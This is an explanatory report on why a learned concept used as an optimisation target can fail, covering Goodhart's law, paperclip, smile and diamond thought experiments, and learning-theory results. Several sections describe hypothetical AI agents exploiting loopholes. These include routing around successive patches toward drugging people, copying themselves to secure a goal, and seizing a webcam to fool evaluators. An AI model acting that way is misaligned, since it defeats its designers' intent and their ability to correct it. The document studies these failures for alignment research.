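# Maximising a Learned Concept: Why a Close Approximation Can Fail under Strong Optimisation

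## What it means to maximise a learned concept

A learned concept is a rule that a computer system derives from examples and uses to tell instances of something from everything else. Much of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on such rules, because nobody knows how to write a definition of "cat" or "spam" or "helpful answer" that a machine could apply. They are mostly used for description, as when a program reports that a photograph shows a cat. But a designer can also use a learned concept as a goal, by connecting it to an agent, a system that chooses among actions by their expected results, and setting the agent to bring about as many instances as it can. Some writers on AI safety argue that a concept may be nearly perfect for description and still fail badly as a goal. Their usual example is an imaginary machine that makes paperclips.

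### From examples to a score

The usual way to teach a machine a concept is to train a classifier. To build one for paperclips, engineers collect several thousand photographs, and people label each one "paperclip" or "not a paperclip". The classifier is a formula with many adjustable constants. It takes in a photograph as a list of numbers and gives a score between 0 and 1, which the engineers read as the probability that the photograph shows a paperclip. At the start the constants are random, so the scores are useless. Training goes through the examples repeatedly, and whenever a paperclip scores too low or something else scores too high, it shifts the constants slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The engineers then test the classifier on labelled photographs they held back from training, and a good one gets nearly all of them right.

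To get a yes-or-no answer, the engineers set a threshold, say 0.5, and count everything that scores above it as a paperclip. The threshold sets the concept boundary, which separates instances from non-instances. The designer cares about the boundary of the intended concept, which is the set of things the designer would accept as paperclips after full consideration. Training gets information about that set only through the labels.

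An invented classifier, small enough to work by hand, shows how the two can part company. Suppose it deals only with pieces of wire and takes account of nothing but the number of bends, *b*. The examples are pins (no bends), hairpins (one), staples (two) and ordinary paperclips (three). Training might settle on this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 4b − 10

A paperclip then scores 0.88 and a staple 0.12, while hairpins and pins score close to 0. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier labels every example correctly. For a tangle of wire with thirty bends, z is 110, and the score is higher than any real paperclip's, differing from 1 only after more than forty decimal places. The training still worked as intended, because no example had more than three bends and so no label contradicted the assumption that more bends make a better paperclip. A formula with its peak at exactly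 three bends would have fitted the same examples just as well.

### When the score becomes the objective

If this classifier inspected wire goods at the end of a factory belt, the tangle would be a curiosity. The machines upstream make pins, staples and clips, and very rarely a snarl that the classifier accepts. Such a snarl is a false positive, meaning that the learned concept accepts it but the intended concept rejects it. If the engineers report an accuracy of 99.99%, that figure is true of the goods on the belt, or more generally of the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of cases from which the examples came.

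If an agent runs the machines with the same formula as its objective, it tries out designs, keeps whichever scores highest, and arrives at the tangle, or at something with three thousand bends. An inspector's cases arrive for reasons unrelated to the score, but the agent selects its cases for scoring high, and the accuracy figure doesn't measure how well the formula works on cases selected that way.

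An article on this effect on LessWrong, an online forum and reference site, uses U for the proxy and V for the true value. U is the measurable quantity that the agent optimises, and V is how good an outcome is by the designer's own standard. An agent that looks for very high U will tend to find outcomes where U overstates V, because high values of U are common among such outcomes. The article compares the agent to a genie that has no wish to twist anybody's words but still ends up in the loopholes of the wish.

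How far this goes depends on optimisation pressure, that is, on how strongly the search selects for high scores. The simplest measure is the number of candidates compared. Suppose that one candidate in a million is a false positive which outscores every real paperclip. An inspector who looks at a thousand random candidates has about one chance in a thousand of ever meeting such a thing. An agent that draws a million candidates and keeps the top scorer ends up with a false positive 63% of the time, and at ten million the chance is above 99.99%. The classifier's error rate is the same throughout. (Where a system changes gradually through training, and does not pick from a list, researchers often measure the pressure by KL divergence, a statistic for how far one probability distribution has moved from another.)

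The arithmetic assumes that the false positives score higher than real paperclips. If they all scored a little below the best paperclips, a longer search would make them rarer among the top-scoring results, and the same error rate would do no harm. We can therefore conclude very little from a classifier's error rate without also knowing where the errors rank. The LessWrong article acknowledges that its account does not settle the exact conditions under which errors cause trouble.

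### Two stories about paperclips

The paperclip maximizer first appeared in print in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom used paperclips twice. The first use is an example of a motive no human would have. A superintelligence could have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. The second use illustrates an accident. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom did not explain what the mistake was. In the version most people know, from his book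 *Superintelligence* (2014), the machine manages a factory and its final goal is to maximise paperclip production.

The other version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who mentioned a machine devoted to making endless paperclips on the Extropians mailing list in March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper. The dates don't settle who thought of it first, because people write conference papers well before the conference. Yudkowsky has since complained that the popular version teaches the wrong lesson. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* reports his view that the people in the story tried to give the machine a goal other than making paperclips, but its internal processes converged on one that looks completely arbitrary from outside. The most efficient way to satisfy this accidental goal is to make a tiny molecular shape, roughly like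 a paperclip. It is natural to guess that the shape would be tiny, because if every object counts equally, the machine does best by making each one as small as it can be and still count. The entry now uses the word "squiggles" so that readers won't picture actual paperclips. This account of how the goal arose comes from Yudkowsky's later statements; the March 2003 message only mentions a mind devoted to paperclips.

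AI researchers would classify Bostrom's accident as a failure of outer alignment, which means specifying the right goal, and Yudkowsky's as a failure of inner alignment, which means getting a trained system to acquire the goal its designers specified. A different distinction matters more in this report.

### Omitted values and wrong boundaries

In the factory version, the machine makes real paperclips. The disaster happens because the goal leaves out everything else people care about, a failure this report calls an omitted value. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* makes the agent's utility proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. This definition fixes exactly how to count paperclips but takes for granted what a paperclip is. Similarly, LessWrong's entry on squiggles describes a machine that eliminates cancer by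 vaporising all humans, though its concept of cancer may be flawless.

A wrong boundary is a different failure, and the stories tend to blur the two. Here the learned concept agrees with the intended one on all ordinary cases and departs from it on strange ones, and the search ends up among the strange ones. Imagine a designer who really does want paperclips and nothing else, and who would watch the Earth turn into stationery with satisfaction. An omitted value costs this designer nothing, since there is no other value to omit. A wrong boundary still ruins the plan: the universe fills with thirty-bend tangles, or with whatever else the formula ranks highest, and contains hardly a paperclip. (Yudkowsky has a name for the tendency of top-scoring solutions to be extreme and atypical: edge instantiation.)

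Yudkowsky's squiggles example is closer to a case of a wrong boundary than to one of an omitted value, but it is more extreme than the argument requires. His machine has acquired a goal with no visible connection to anything its makers wanted, whereas the claim about boundaries concerns a machine that passed every test its makers thought to apply in training.

The obvious remedy for an omitted value, adding it to the goal, doesn't solve the boundary problem. A machine built to make paperclips while keeping people alive, free and reasonably happy would presumably have to learn "alive", "free" and "happy" from examples too, and each of those concepts would have its own boundary. The problem also applies to sensible goals, so it would remain even if nobody were foolish enough to build a paperclip maximizer.

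A machine clever enough to be dangerous would very likely know what its designers meant by a paperclip, but this knowledge helps only if its objective already refers to what they meant. Bostrom himself proposed having a superintelligence help work out what people really intend by a request, so that they need not spell out every goal in detail. He added that the choice of its top-level goal would still be of the utmost importance, because an agent judges every option by its current goals, including the option of changing them. By the bent-wire formula, a tangle is an excellent paperclip, and an agent that replaced the formula with the designer's real meaning would expect a lower score by that formula. Designers could build in a reference to the real meaning by having the agent treat U as an estimate of V and improve the estimate as it learns. LessWrong's article on U and V calls this the obvious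 thing to want, but points out that the instruction "treat U as an estimate of V" also needs a definition, which the same search would test for mistakes.

### Goodhart's law

The suspicion that a good indicator makes a poor target began outside AI. In the early 1970s central banks started using the money supply as a guide for controlling inflation. Of the several measures available, each country chose the one that had kept the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. Charles Goodhart, who spent many years at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures chosen as targets. At a Sydney conference in July 1975, whose papers the Reserve Bank of Australia published the following year, he proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed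 upon it ...".

Most people know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", a wording Goodhart credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) discusses the auditing of British universities rather than monetary policy.

Goodhart's law is only slight evidence. Goodhart describes it as a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. Its usual mechanism also differs from the one in the bent-wire example. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains it with a government that notices that sales of wedding rings predict births, and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. Couples then marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the correlation disappears. Goodhart's own cases also depend on people adjusting their behaviour to a new rule, as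 does LessWrong's example of IBM, which once paid its programmers by the line of code. When an agent maximises a learned concept, the failure doesn't require anyone to react. In the bent-wire example, the tangle outscored the paperclip from the moment training ended, and the search only had to find it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, observe that people have stretched the law well beyond its original sense, and distinguish several ways optimising a metric can go wrong.

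For learned concepts, the law provides a name and a reason for suspicion, but the claim needs separate support. The first part of the claim is that the examples leave some of the concept's boundary undecided, so training has to settle that portion and may settle some of it wrongly. The second part is that a strong search for high scores finds those errors. Either part could be false of a particular system. The examples might fix the boundary everywhere the search can reach, or the false positives might never score higher than real instances of the concept.

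## Thought experiments about paperclips, smiles and burritos

### A kilogram of steel

In the bent-wire example, the formula gave a strange object a higher score than any real paperclip. A recogniser can cause similar trouble by ignoring a property. Suppose engineers train one on photographs of ordinary paperclips, each weighing 1 gram and measuring 3 centimetres, mixed with photographs of nails, coins and keys. It learns to accept wire bent into the familiar double loop and reject everything else. It learns nothing about size, because the paperclips were all the same size and their shape was enough to distinguish them from the other objects. It also learns nothing about holding paper, because none of the photographs showed a paperclip doing so.

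An agent now receives a kilogram of steel and the goal of making as many objects as possible that the recogniser accepts. An honest manufacturer would get 1,000 paperclips out of the steel. But if the agent divides every length by some factor *k*, each object needs only 1/k³ as much metal, and the number of objects becomes

N = 1,000 × k³

At k = 2 the agent makes 8,000 clips, each 1.5 centimetres long. These would still hold a few sheets, so a designer who saw only the change from k = 1 to k = 2 would conclude that the goal was a good one. At k = 10 it makes a million clips, each 3 millimetres long and useless. At k = 1,000 it makes 10¹² objects, each weighing a billionth of a gram and shorter than the width of a hair. A heap of them would look like grey powder, but the recogniser accepts every one when given a suitably magnified photograph. The score is now a billion times higher than at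 k = 1, while the number of usable paperclips has fallen from 1,000 to none.

To exclude the powder, the designer adds a rule that each clip must be at least 3 centimetres long. This would work if the agent could change only the overall scale, because the best design left would be the ordinary paperclip, but the agent can also make the wire thinner. At a hundredth of the thickness, a full-length clip needs a ten-thousandth of the steel, so the kilogram yields 10 million clips, all too limp to hold anything. The designer then requires each clip to weigh a gram, and the agent makes up the weight with clay. Using one part steel to 99 parts clay, it gets 100,000 clips that crumble at first use. A third rule, that clips must be solid steel, brings the number down to 1,000. The agent can no longer gain anything from odd designs, although it still has no reason to choose steel springy enough to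 grip. If it can reach beyond the kilogram, it will look for more steel.

### Banning the last mistake

AI safety writers call this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, describes the general form in *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose X is the best option by the agent's criterion, and the designers add a penalty P that they believe excludes it. The next-best option may then be X′, the option most similar to X that doesn't trigger P. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behaviour probably ranked high under the agent's original reward. A patch leaves most of that reward in place, so whatever made X attractive still makes similar options attractive.

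Arbital's own example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When its programmers give it more computing power, it starts planning to give people heroin. They subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, so it thinks about inventing a new one. When they penalise it for forcing any psychoactive drug on anybody, it plans to build a separate machine to give people the drugs, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run advertisements persuading people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, it goes back to taking out the garbage. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates. Every patch stops the plan that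 prompted it, and the AI behaves well at the start and again after the last patch, so programmers who judged by results would think they were making progress.

The article limits the claim to cases that meet three conditions. The agent must be searching for whatever satisfies its criterion, the domain must be too rich for the designers to list all the neighbours of a bad option, and the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because anyone can check all nine squares and find that none is a near-copy of the centre. Chess meets the second condition but fails the third, because a chess program has an exact definition of winning and so doesn't need an endless series of patches. The steel example stopped producing surprises at the third rule because the agent had so little left to vary.

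Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under Arbital's article that he mostly agreed but drew a different conclusion. A system told to maximise something while avoiding a list of bad solutions looked "totally doomed" to him, so he didn't expect sensible people to build one. He took the problem as a reason to avoid directly defined goals altogether. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced AI systems would internally maximise anything over a rich space of options. Yudkowsky thought they would, but if Christiano is right that they won't, nobody will build the kind of machine described in the heroin story.

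### Smiles

The best-known dispute about a learned goal concerns smiling faces. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* reports that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, when he first considered how to give AI good values, suggested making humans smile as the goal. An AI could learn to recognise smiles from pictures, and Hibbard expected the smiles to come with happiness. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. As in the steel example, he reasoned that the AI could make more faces if it made them smaller.

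Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) quotes an indignant reply from Hibbard. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build a system that recognised human expressions more accurately than we do, and that it would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures. No human mistakes a molecular smiley for a happy person, so a recogniser that rejected everything a careful human would reject would not accept one. But Hibbard infers this from the recogniser's accuracy, and accuracy on ordinary faces doesn't show that it would reject objects an agent has designed to pass. Even flawless recognition of smiles would not be enough, because the goal doesn't include happiness, and a surgeon could fix a permanent smile on a miserable person's face.

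Yudkowsky's scenario is a good answer to anyone who thinks training on smiling faces must produce a machine that makes people happy. It describes how training could go as planned and still produce a terrible result, and no step is obviously impossible. But we can't learn from it, or from further argument, how often a trained recogniser would accept molecular faces, or whether an agent would find them before its makers noticed something odd. The steel example has the same weakness. Its recogniser is assumed to ignore size, but it might have learned not to if every photograph had included a ruler and the examples had included a few undersized rejects. People who invent thought experiments also tend to pick blind spots that make good stories, so the number of such stories is poor evidence of how common the blind spots are.

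Testing a weak version of the machine might not reveal the problem either. Arbital points out that an AI unable to build molecular faces could raise its score only by ordinary means, such as making people happy, so it would appear to work as intended until it could build them.

Arbital credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general principle that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to drive the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. An AI that maximised only human safety would reduce human freedom to zero. This makes edge instantiation worse than plain ambiguity. If an agent picked at random from the wide range of things that "smile" could cover, its designer would occasionally get an odd result. A maximiser produces odd results systematically, because the highest scores tend to lie at the edge of that range. However, the agent changes a neglected feature only when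 doing so raises the score. It shrinks its paperclips because small ones save steel, but it has no reason to change their colour. Arbital calls the problem "hypothesized", and assumes that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down in full, since if they were simple, the highest-scoring outcome would be the one people wanted.

### A burrito

In the burrito problem, the agent has to make only one burrito, but it must really be a burrito and be safe to eat. Suppose its makers show it five burritos and five other things, and it looks for the simplest rule that separates them. None of the other things is a burrito laced with botulinum toxin, so the rule need not exclude poisoned burritos. If the makers add a botulinum burrito to the counterexamples, the agent may learn to avoid botulinum but not ricin. If they add ricin, it may still not learn to avoid radioactive iodine. Better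 photographs won't help, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

It seems perverse that a machine should need telling about each poison separately, when "poisonous" is a single word. Arbital replies that the word compresses a great deal. In terms of molecular biology, the set of substances that a human can safely eat has a very complicated outline, and people reduce it to one scale running from harmless to deadly. A short list of labelled examples is unlikely to pin down that outline. (One proposed remedy is to have the AI learn the narrowest simple rule that covers its positive examples.)

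The burrito example shows an undecided boundary, but the AI has no reason to end up on the wrong side of it. Most possible fillings are not botulinum, and an AI that used ordinary groceries would probably make an edible burrito. The danger grows if the task also rewards unusual ingredients, for instance by requiring the burrito to keep for ten years.

### A cauldron

An agent can take extreme measures even to reach a modest goal, one it has either met or not, though such a goal seems much safer than making as many things as possible. Arbital illustrates this with the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an agent to fill a cauldron, thinking of four buckets of water, and it floods the workplace. A goal that gives more points for more water would explain the flood. A rule against moving more than 50 kilograms of material doesn't prevent it, because the agent can stay under the limit while building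 other agents to do the carrying. Now suppose the goal is worth 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. The agent can't be sure of success, since it might malfunction or somebody might take water out, so it maximises the probability. Pouring four buckets and shutting down gives a 99.9% chance of success, but the agent makes copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron because that raises the chance to 99.99%.

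The pressure towards extremes remains, but it can be far weaker than before. Suppose the agent with the kilogram of steel has an order for at least 1,000 objects that the recogniser accepts, and its machine spoils one clip in a thousand. At the ordinary size, the steel makes exactly 1,000 clips, and the chance that all of them are good is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the agent makes each clip 1% smaller in every direction, it gets 1,030 of them, and the chance that more than 30 will be faulty is roughly 1 in 10³⁴. These clips differ from the standard paperclip by 1%, compared with a factor of a thousand under the open-ended goal, and they still hold paper. An agent with no other concern would keep shrinking them to reduce the remaining risk, but almost any competing consideration, even a penny's charge for adjusting the machine, would stop it.

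A similar penalty for soaking the floor could prevent the flood. Flooding the workplace raises the expected score by only 0.0009, so any penalty larger than that would make four buckets the better plan. The designers would then have to specify what else to penalise, and Arbital treats finding a general measure of an agent's impact on the world as an open problem.

Another suggestion is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999 without looking for the best one. Flooding the workplace also qualifies, so the outcome depends on which acceptable plan the agent finds first. If some part of the program that proposes plans is maximising a quantity of its own, such as the disk space saved in Arbital's example, that part may favour the flood. The satisficer might also build a second agent that does maximise, since that is an easy way to reach 0.999. The argument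 shows that these failures are possible, but not that they are likely. If the planner tends to propose familiar plans first, the agent will fetch four buckets and stop.

### Diamonds

Perhaps paperclips and smiles go wrong only because they are vague. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, chose a goal that doesn't have this defect. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The agent has to maximise the total time that carbon atoms spend in this condition, and it may use as much computing power as it likes. In theory, no strange object can satisfy the definition without being diamond. (A crisp definition can still contain a slip. A reader named Malcolm Ocean quoted the text with "three" where it now has "four", and asked whether that was right. Carbon bound to three other carbon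 atoms is graphite, so the machine would have filled the universe with pencil lead.)

Even with the right number, nobody knew how to write the program. The agent has to count the diamonds in its own model of the world, and Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why that is hard. It starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that might account for its sensor data. The program that best predicts the signal from AIXI's webcam may well contain a detailed world, but nothing in it is labelled "carbon", and there is no general rule for finding the carbon atoms. The designers do know how to read the webcam signal, but if they ask for pictures of diamonds, the agent can have something seize the webcam and put pictures in front of it.

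The designers could instead force the agent to think in atoms. Suppose they know the physics of 1900, and every model the agent considers represents a carbon atom as a token numbered 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. They can then easily write the goal as a count of the 6s that have exactly four other 6s on their lists. This fails when the agent finds evidence of nuclei and quantum physics. The agent can conceive only of universes made of indivisible atoms, and the simplest one that fits the evidence contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the result to the webcam. The agent then tries to make diamond in the imaginary world outside the computer and stops trying to make it in ours. A commonsense agent would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, but according to Arbital, there was no known formula for that step.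 The step also raises new questions about the boundary of the concept, such as whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon.

This story is further from practice than the others, because AIXI could never run on a real computer and the failure depends on a revolution in physics. According to Arbital, though, a real agent would probably meet the same difficulty earlier, when it finds a more efficient way of representing diamonds. A system that learned "diamond" from examples would form the concept inside its own model, so nobody would have to write the connection by hand. But the definition would not be handwritten either, so it would lose the clarity that made diamonds a good example.

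### An agent that would rather not be fooled

The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks that many arguments of this kind rest on a peculiar idea of what an agent is. *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (Turner, 2022) distinguishes an agent that wants diamonds from an agent that wants some evaluator to rate its plans highly for diamond production. Only the second agent gains from a plan that fools the evaluator but produces no diamonds.

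Turner illustrates the difference with two versions of a man called Bill. In one, Bill finds his workshop windows shattered and his diamonds gone. He may compare several ideas for what to do and pick the one that seems best, but his aim is to get the diamonds back. In the other, Bill lies on his bed wanting only to believe that he has diamonds, and studies psychology and neuroscience to get better at deceiving himself. Turner thinks an AI built to maximise an evaluator's score is like the second Bill, and that improving the evaluator won't solve the problem. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence.

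Turner admits that the first kind of agent can also make terrible mistakes. One correspondent imagined a child who cares about working hard, reads that neurosurgery might cure his distraction, and dies after asking a friend to operate. Turner points out that the child wasn't looking for a plan that would fool him. An agent that searches all possible plans for the one with the highest score is bound to examine the most misleading ones, while an agent that thinks of a few sensible plans will come across those only by accident.

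Whether this would save the steel depends on what the agent counts as a paperclip. If it has the designer's concept and uses the recogniser only as an instrument, it will treat the classification of grey powder as paperclips as an error. But if its own concept is the one the recogniser learned, the powder counts as paperclips, just as the tangle did under the bent-wire formula, and the agent can turn the whole kilogram to powder without trying to fool anyone.

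Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made a related argument in the comments on the essay. He agreed that agents which maximise an evaluator's score are at risk, but asked what the alternative was and why it should be safer. Turner's example of a good agent was a child who values working hard and behaving well. Shah asked why the training wouldn't instead produce an "almost-value-child", who values challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. He thought instilling exactly the right value was as unrealistic as building a perfect evaluator. Nor did it reassure him that a realistic agent considers only two or three plans, because the process that produces a capable agent's plans already involves a good deal of selection.

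Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. On his account, a value is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. Weakening one makes an agent stop adjusting its plans in some respect, but needn't lead it to build a universe without diamonds. He observed that people love their mothers for years, although there is no exactly correct way to do so. His answer is plausible for an agent that, like most people, has many moderate motives that hold one another in check. It is less reassuring about an agent with one dominant motive and great power, and people offer little evidence about such agents.

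Shah later illustrated the difficulty with an AI that truly values diamonds and runs fleets of factories to make them. The AI discovers a process that uses slightly less energy but leaves some impurities in the diamonds. At that scale, even a 0.001% energy saving is enormous, so the AI has good reason to ask how impure a diamond can be before it stops being a diamond. It isn't trying to trick itself, and it may think about the question very carefully. But its answer will depend on where its concept of diamond ends, and it learned that concept from a limited set of examples that may not have included any borderline cases.

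## What learning theory says a set of examples leaves undecided

### The number game

Somebody has a rule in mind for sorting whole numbers and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances, while 4, 14 and 28 are not. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* lists several rules that fit these examples. The simplest is "all odd numbers". "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is narrower, and "all primes between 3 and 19" is narrower still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" also fits, though it isn't simple. These rules give the same answers for all seven examples but different answers for 9 and 21.

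The rule a learner picks may hardly matter for sorting the small numbers that come up in conversation. But if an agent has to write down the largest instance it can, it stops at 19 under any of the narrower rules, whereas under "all odd numbers" it keeps adding digits until it runs out of paper.

Many rules can fit the same examples, even when there are few possible inputs. If only the numbers from 1 to 30 exist, a rule labels each of them yes or no. The examples fix seven of these labels and leave 23 open, so 2²³ rules, or about 8.4 million, fit the examples. Half of these rules accept 9 and half reject it, and the same is true of every other unlabelled number. A learner that gave all of them equal weight would therefore assign each unlabelled number a 50% chance of being accepted. To do better than chance, it must favour some rules over others before it looks at the data, and this preference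 is its inductive bias.

A neural network's bias comes from its structure and from the way training adjusts it, rather than from a rule someone wrote down. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes a general bias towards simple features, which often helps but sometimes leads a network to a shortcut. A network that learns to recognise insects from nature photographs may rely on the leaves behind them, and fail when an insect sits on something else. In Arbital's example, all the photographs of camouflaged tanks happen to have been taken on sunny days, and all those of empty forests on cloudy ones. "Tanks", "sunny days" and "brighter pixels" all fit these photographs, and "brighter pixels" is by far the simplest.

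Maier and colleagues conclude that some inputs will keep producing errors however large models and datasets become. This is very likely true, but it leaves open how common such inputs are and how highly the learned concept scores them.

### What an accuracy guarantee promises

Learning from examples often works, and the standard explanation is a guarantee called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. If a rule is learned from *m* examples drawn at random from the training distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ it errs on at most a fraction ε of further cases from the same distribution.

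The proof is short if the learner chooses from a list of H rules, at least one of them correct, and picks any that fits the examples. A rule with an error rate above ε has a chance below 1 − ε of getting one random example right, and so a chance below (1 − ε)^m of getting all *m* right. That is less than exp(−εm). The chance that any bad rule on the list survives is at most H times as large. To keep it below δ, it is enough to have

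m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

If a learner has a million rules to choose from, and ε and δ are both 1%, 1,843 examples are enough. This number is small because the guarantee allows the learner to be wrong about anything sufficiently rare. If a kind of object turns up once in 10,000 cases, there is an 83% chance that none of the 1,843 examples includes it. A learned rule that wrongly accepts every such object has an error rate only 0.01 percentage points higher, and the guarantee still holds.

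### Picking the best of N

Let *e* be the probability that a candidate drawn from the starting distribution is a false positive. Suppose a search draws N candidates from that distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. It can end up with a false positive only if it drew at least one. The chance of that is at most N × e, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This bound holds no matter how highly the false positives score.

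How close the search comes to the bound depends on the ranking. If every false positive outscores every true instance, as in the earlier one-in-a-million example, the search picks a false positive whenever it draws at least one. With N independent draws, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − e)^N. For e = 0.0001, the probabilities are as follows.

| Candidates compared (N) | Upper bound, N × e | Chance if false positives score highest |
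|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 100,000 | none | over 99.99% |

The upper rows are encouraging for anyone who wants to use a learned concept as a goal. A designer who compares 1,000 candidates and accepts a 1% risk of selecting a false positive needs a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, and can test for that rate without knowing how the errors rank. If about 300,000 random cases contain no false positives, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is low enough. But the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so comparing a million candidates requires about 300 million test cases.

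The bound also assumes that the search draws its candidates from the distribution on which the designer measured *e*. More generally, it holds for any search that makes no outcome more than N times as likely as it was under that distribution. An agent that designs its own objects can produce a thirty-bend tangle that the factory would never have made by accident. The bound does not apply to this agent for any finite N, because the tangle's probability has risen from zero.

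### Where the rule has to be accurate

Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015), in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, proved that for some problems no method can find the best option from the examples. Their problem resembles choosing a fixed number of newspapers to advertise in, so as to reach as many different readers as possible. If the advertiser can ask how many people any given selection reaches, repeatedly adding the newspaper that brings in the most new readers achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. A learner can also predict the reach of nearly all selections very closely from a manageable number of sampled ones. Yet no manageable number of samples, from any distribution, guarantees a selection that reaches any fixed fraction of the best total.

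The proof constructs a case in which the samples don't show which selection of papers is best. The papers belong to groups. In one good group the readerships hardly overlap, while in each of the others they overlap heavily. A small sample contains only a few papers from each group, and the construction makes a few papers from the good group reach exactly as many people as a few from a bad one. A large sample also includes other papers that together reach everybody, so its total readership doesn't help identify the good group either. The best selection takes all its papers from the good group, and a random sample almost never does.

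These functions are contrived, but they show that average accuracy is not always enough for optimisation. Balkanski and colleagues also found kinds of function for which complete accuracy is unnecessary. For example, when the value of a selection is that of its best single item, samples can be enough to find a nearly optimal choice even though they are not enough to recover the function.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. They measured the damage by regret, the shortfall from the best behaviour available. A sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret, but no fixed level of error rules out high regret for every distribution of data. They attribute the problem mainly to optimisation itself, which moves the system away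 from the cases on which the error was measured.

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for several standard methods and classes of problem, the learned function needs to be accurate only at the points the search visits. In the bent-wire example, an agent that starts from an ordinary paperclip and adds one bend at a time would stop at three if the formula correctly gave four bends a lower score, so it would never use the formula's score for thirty. If the agent can jump straight to thirty, the formula needs to be accurate there too. The result is encouraging for a designer who knows in advance which points the search will visit, which is easier with a simple search procedure than with an agent that makes its own plans.

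### Fifty networks that passed the same test

Modern networks learn from far more than the number game's seven examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues examined how much a large training set leaves undecided. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different rules that do equally well on held-out examples. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varying only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training.

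The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test photographs, but their scores on corrupted versions of those photographs varied widely. Two copies typically disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of those in ObjectNet, a collection that shows household objects at odd angles and in unexpected places. Medical classifiers behaved similarly. Networks that were equally good at grading photographs of the retina differed in how well they graded photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data, and networks that identified skin conditions differed in how well they handled particular skin types.

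*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) later compared a wide range of models and found that those with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on unfamiliar data too. The relation was weaker in some cases, including certain artificial corruptions and a set of tissue images. This is compatible with the finding of D'Amour and colleagues, because they compared models that looked equally good, while Miller and colleagues compared better models with worse ones. Two networks with the same accuracy on ObjectNet can also disagree on half the pictures if they make different mistakes.

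These experiments show that, in practice, a learner can arrive at different rules that fit the same examples, and that chance can determine which one. They are weaker evidence about maximisation because the photographs were not chosen for their high scores, unlike images that researchers optimise against a classifier.

### Natural abstractions

The count of 8.4 million rules treats every list of verdicts as a possible concept, but perhaps hardly any are. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the world itself favours certain concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, starts from the observation that only a little of the information in a system matters far away from it. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but for most purposes elsewhere its temperature and a few other quantities are enough. Wentworth claims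 that these short summaries are the concepts people use, and that many kinds of minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones.

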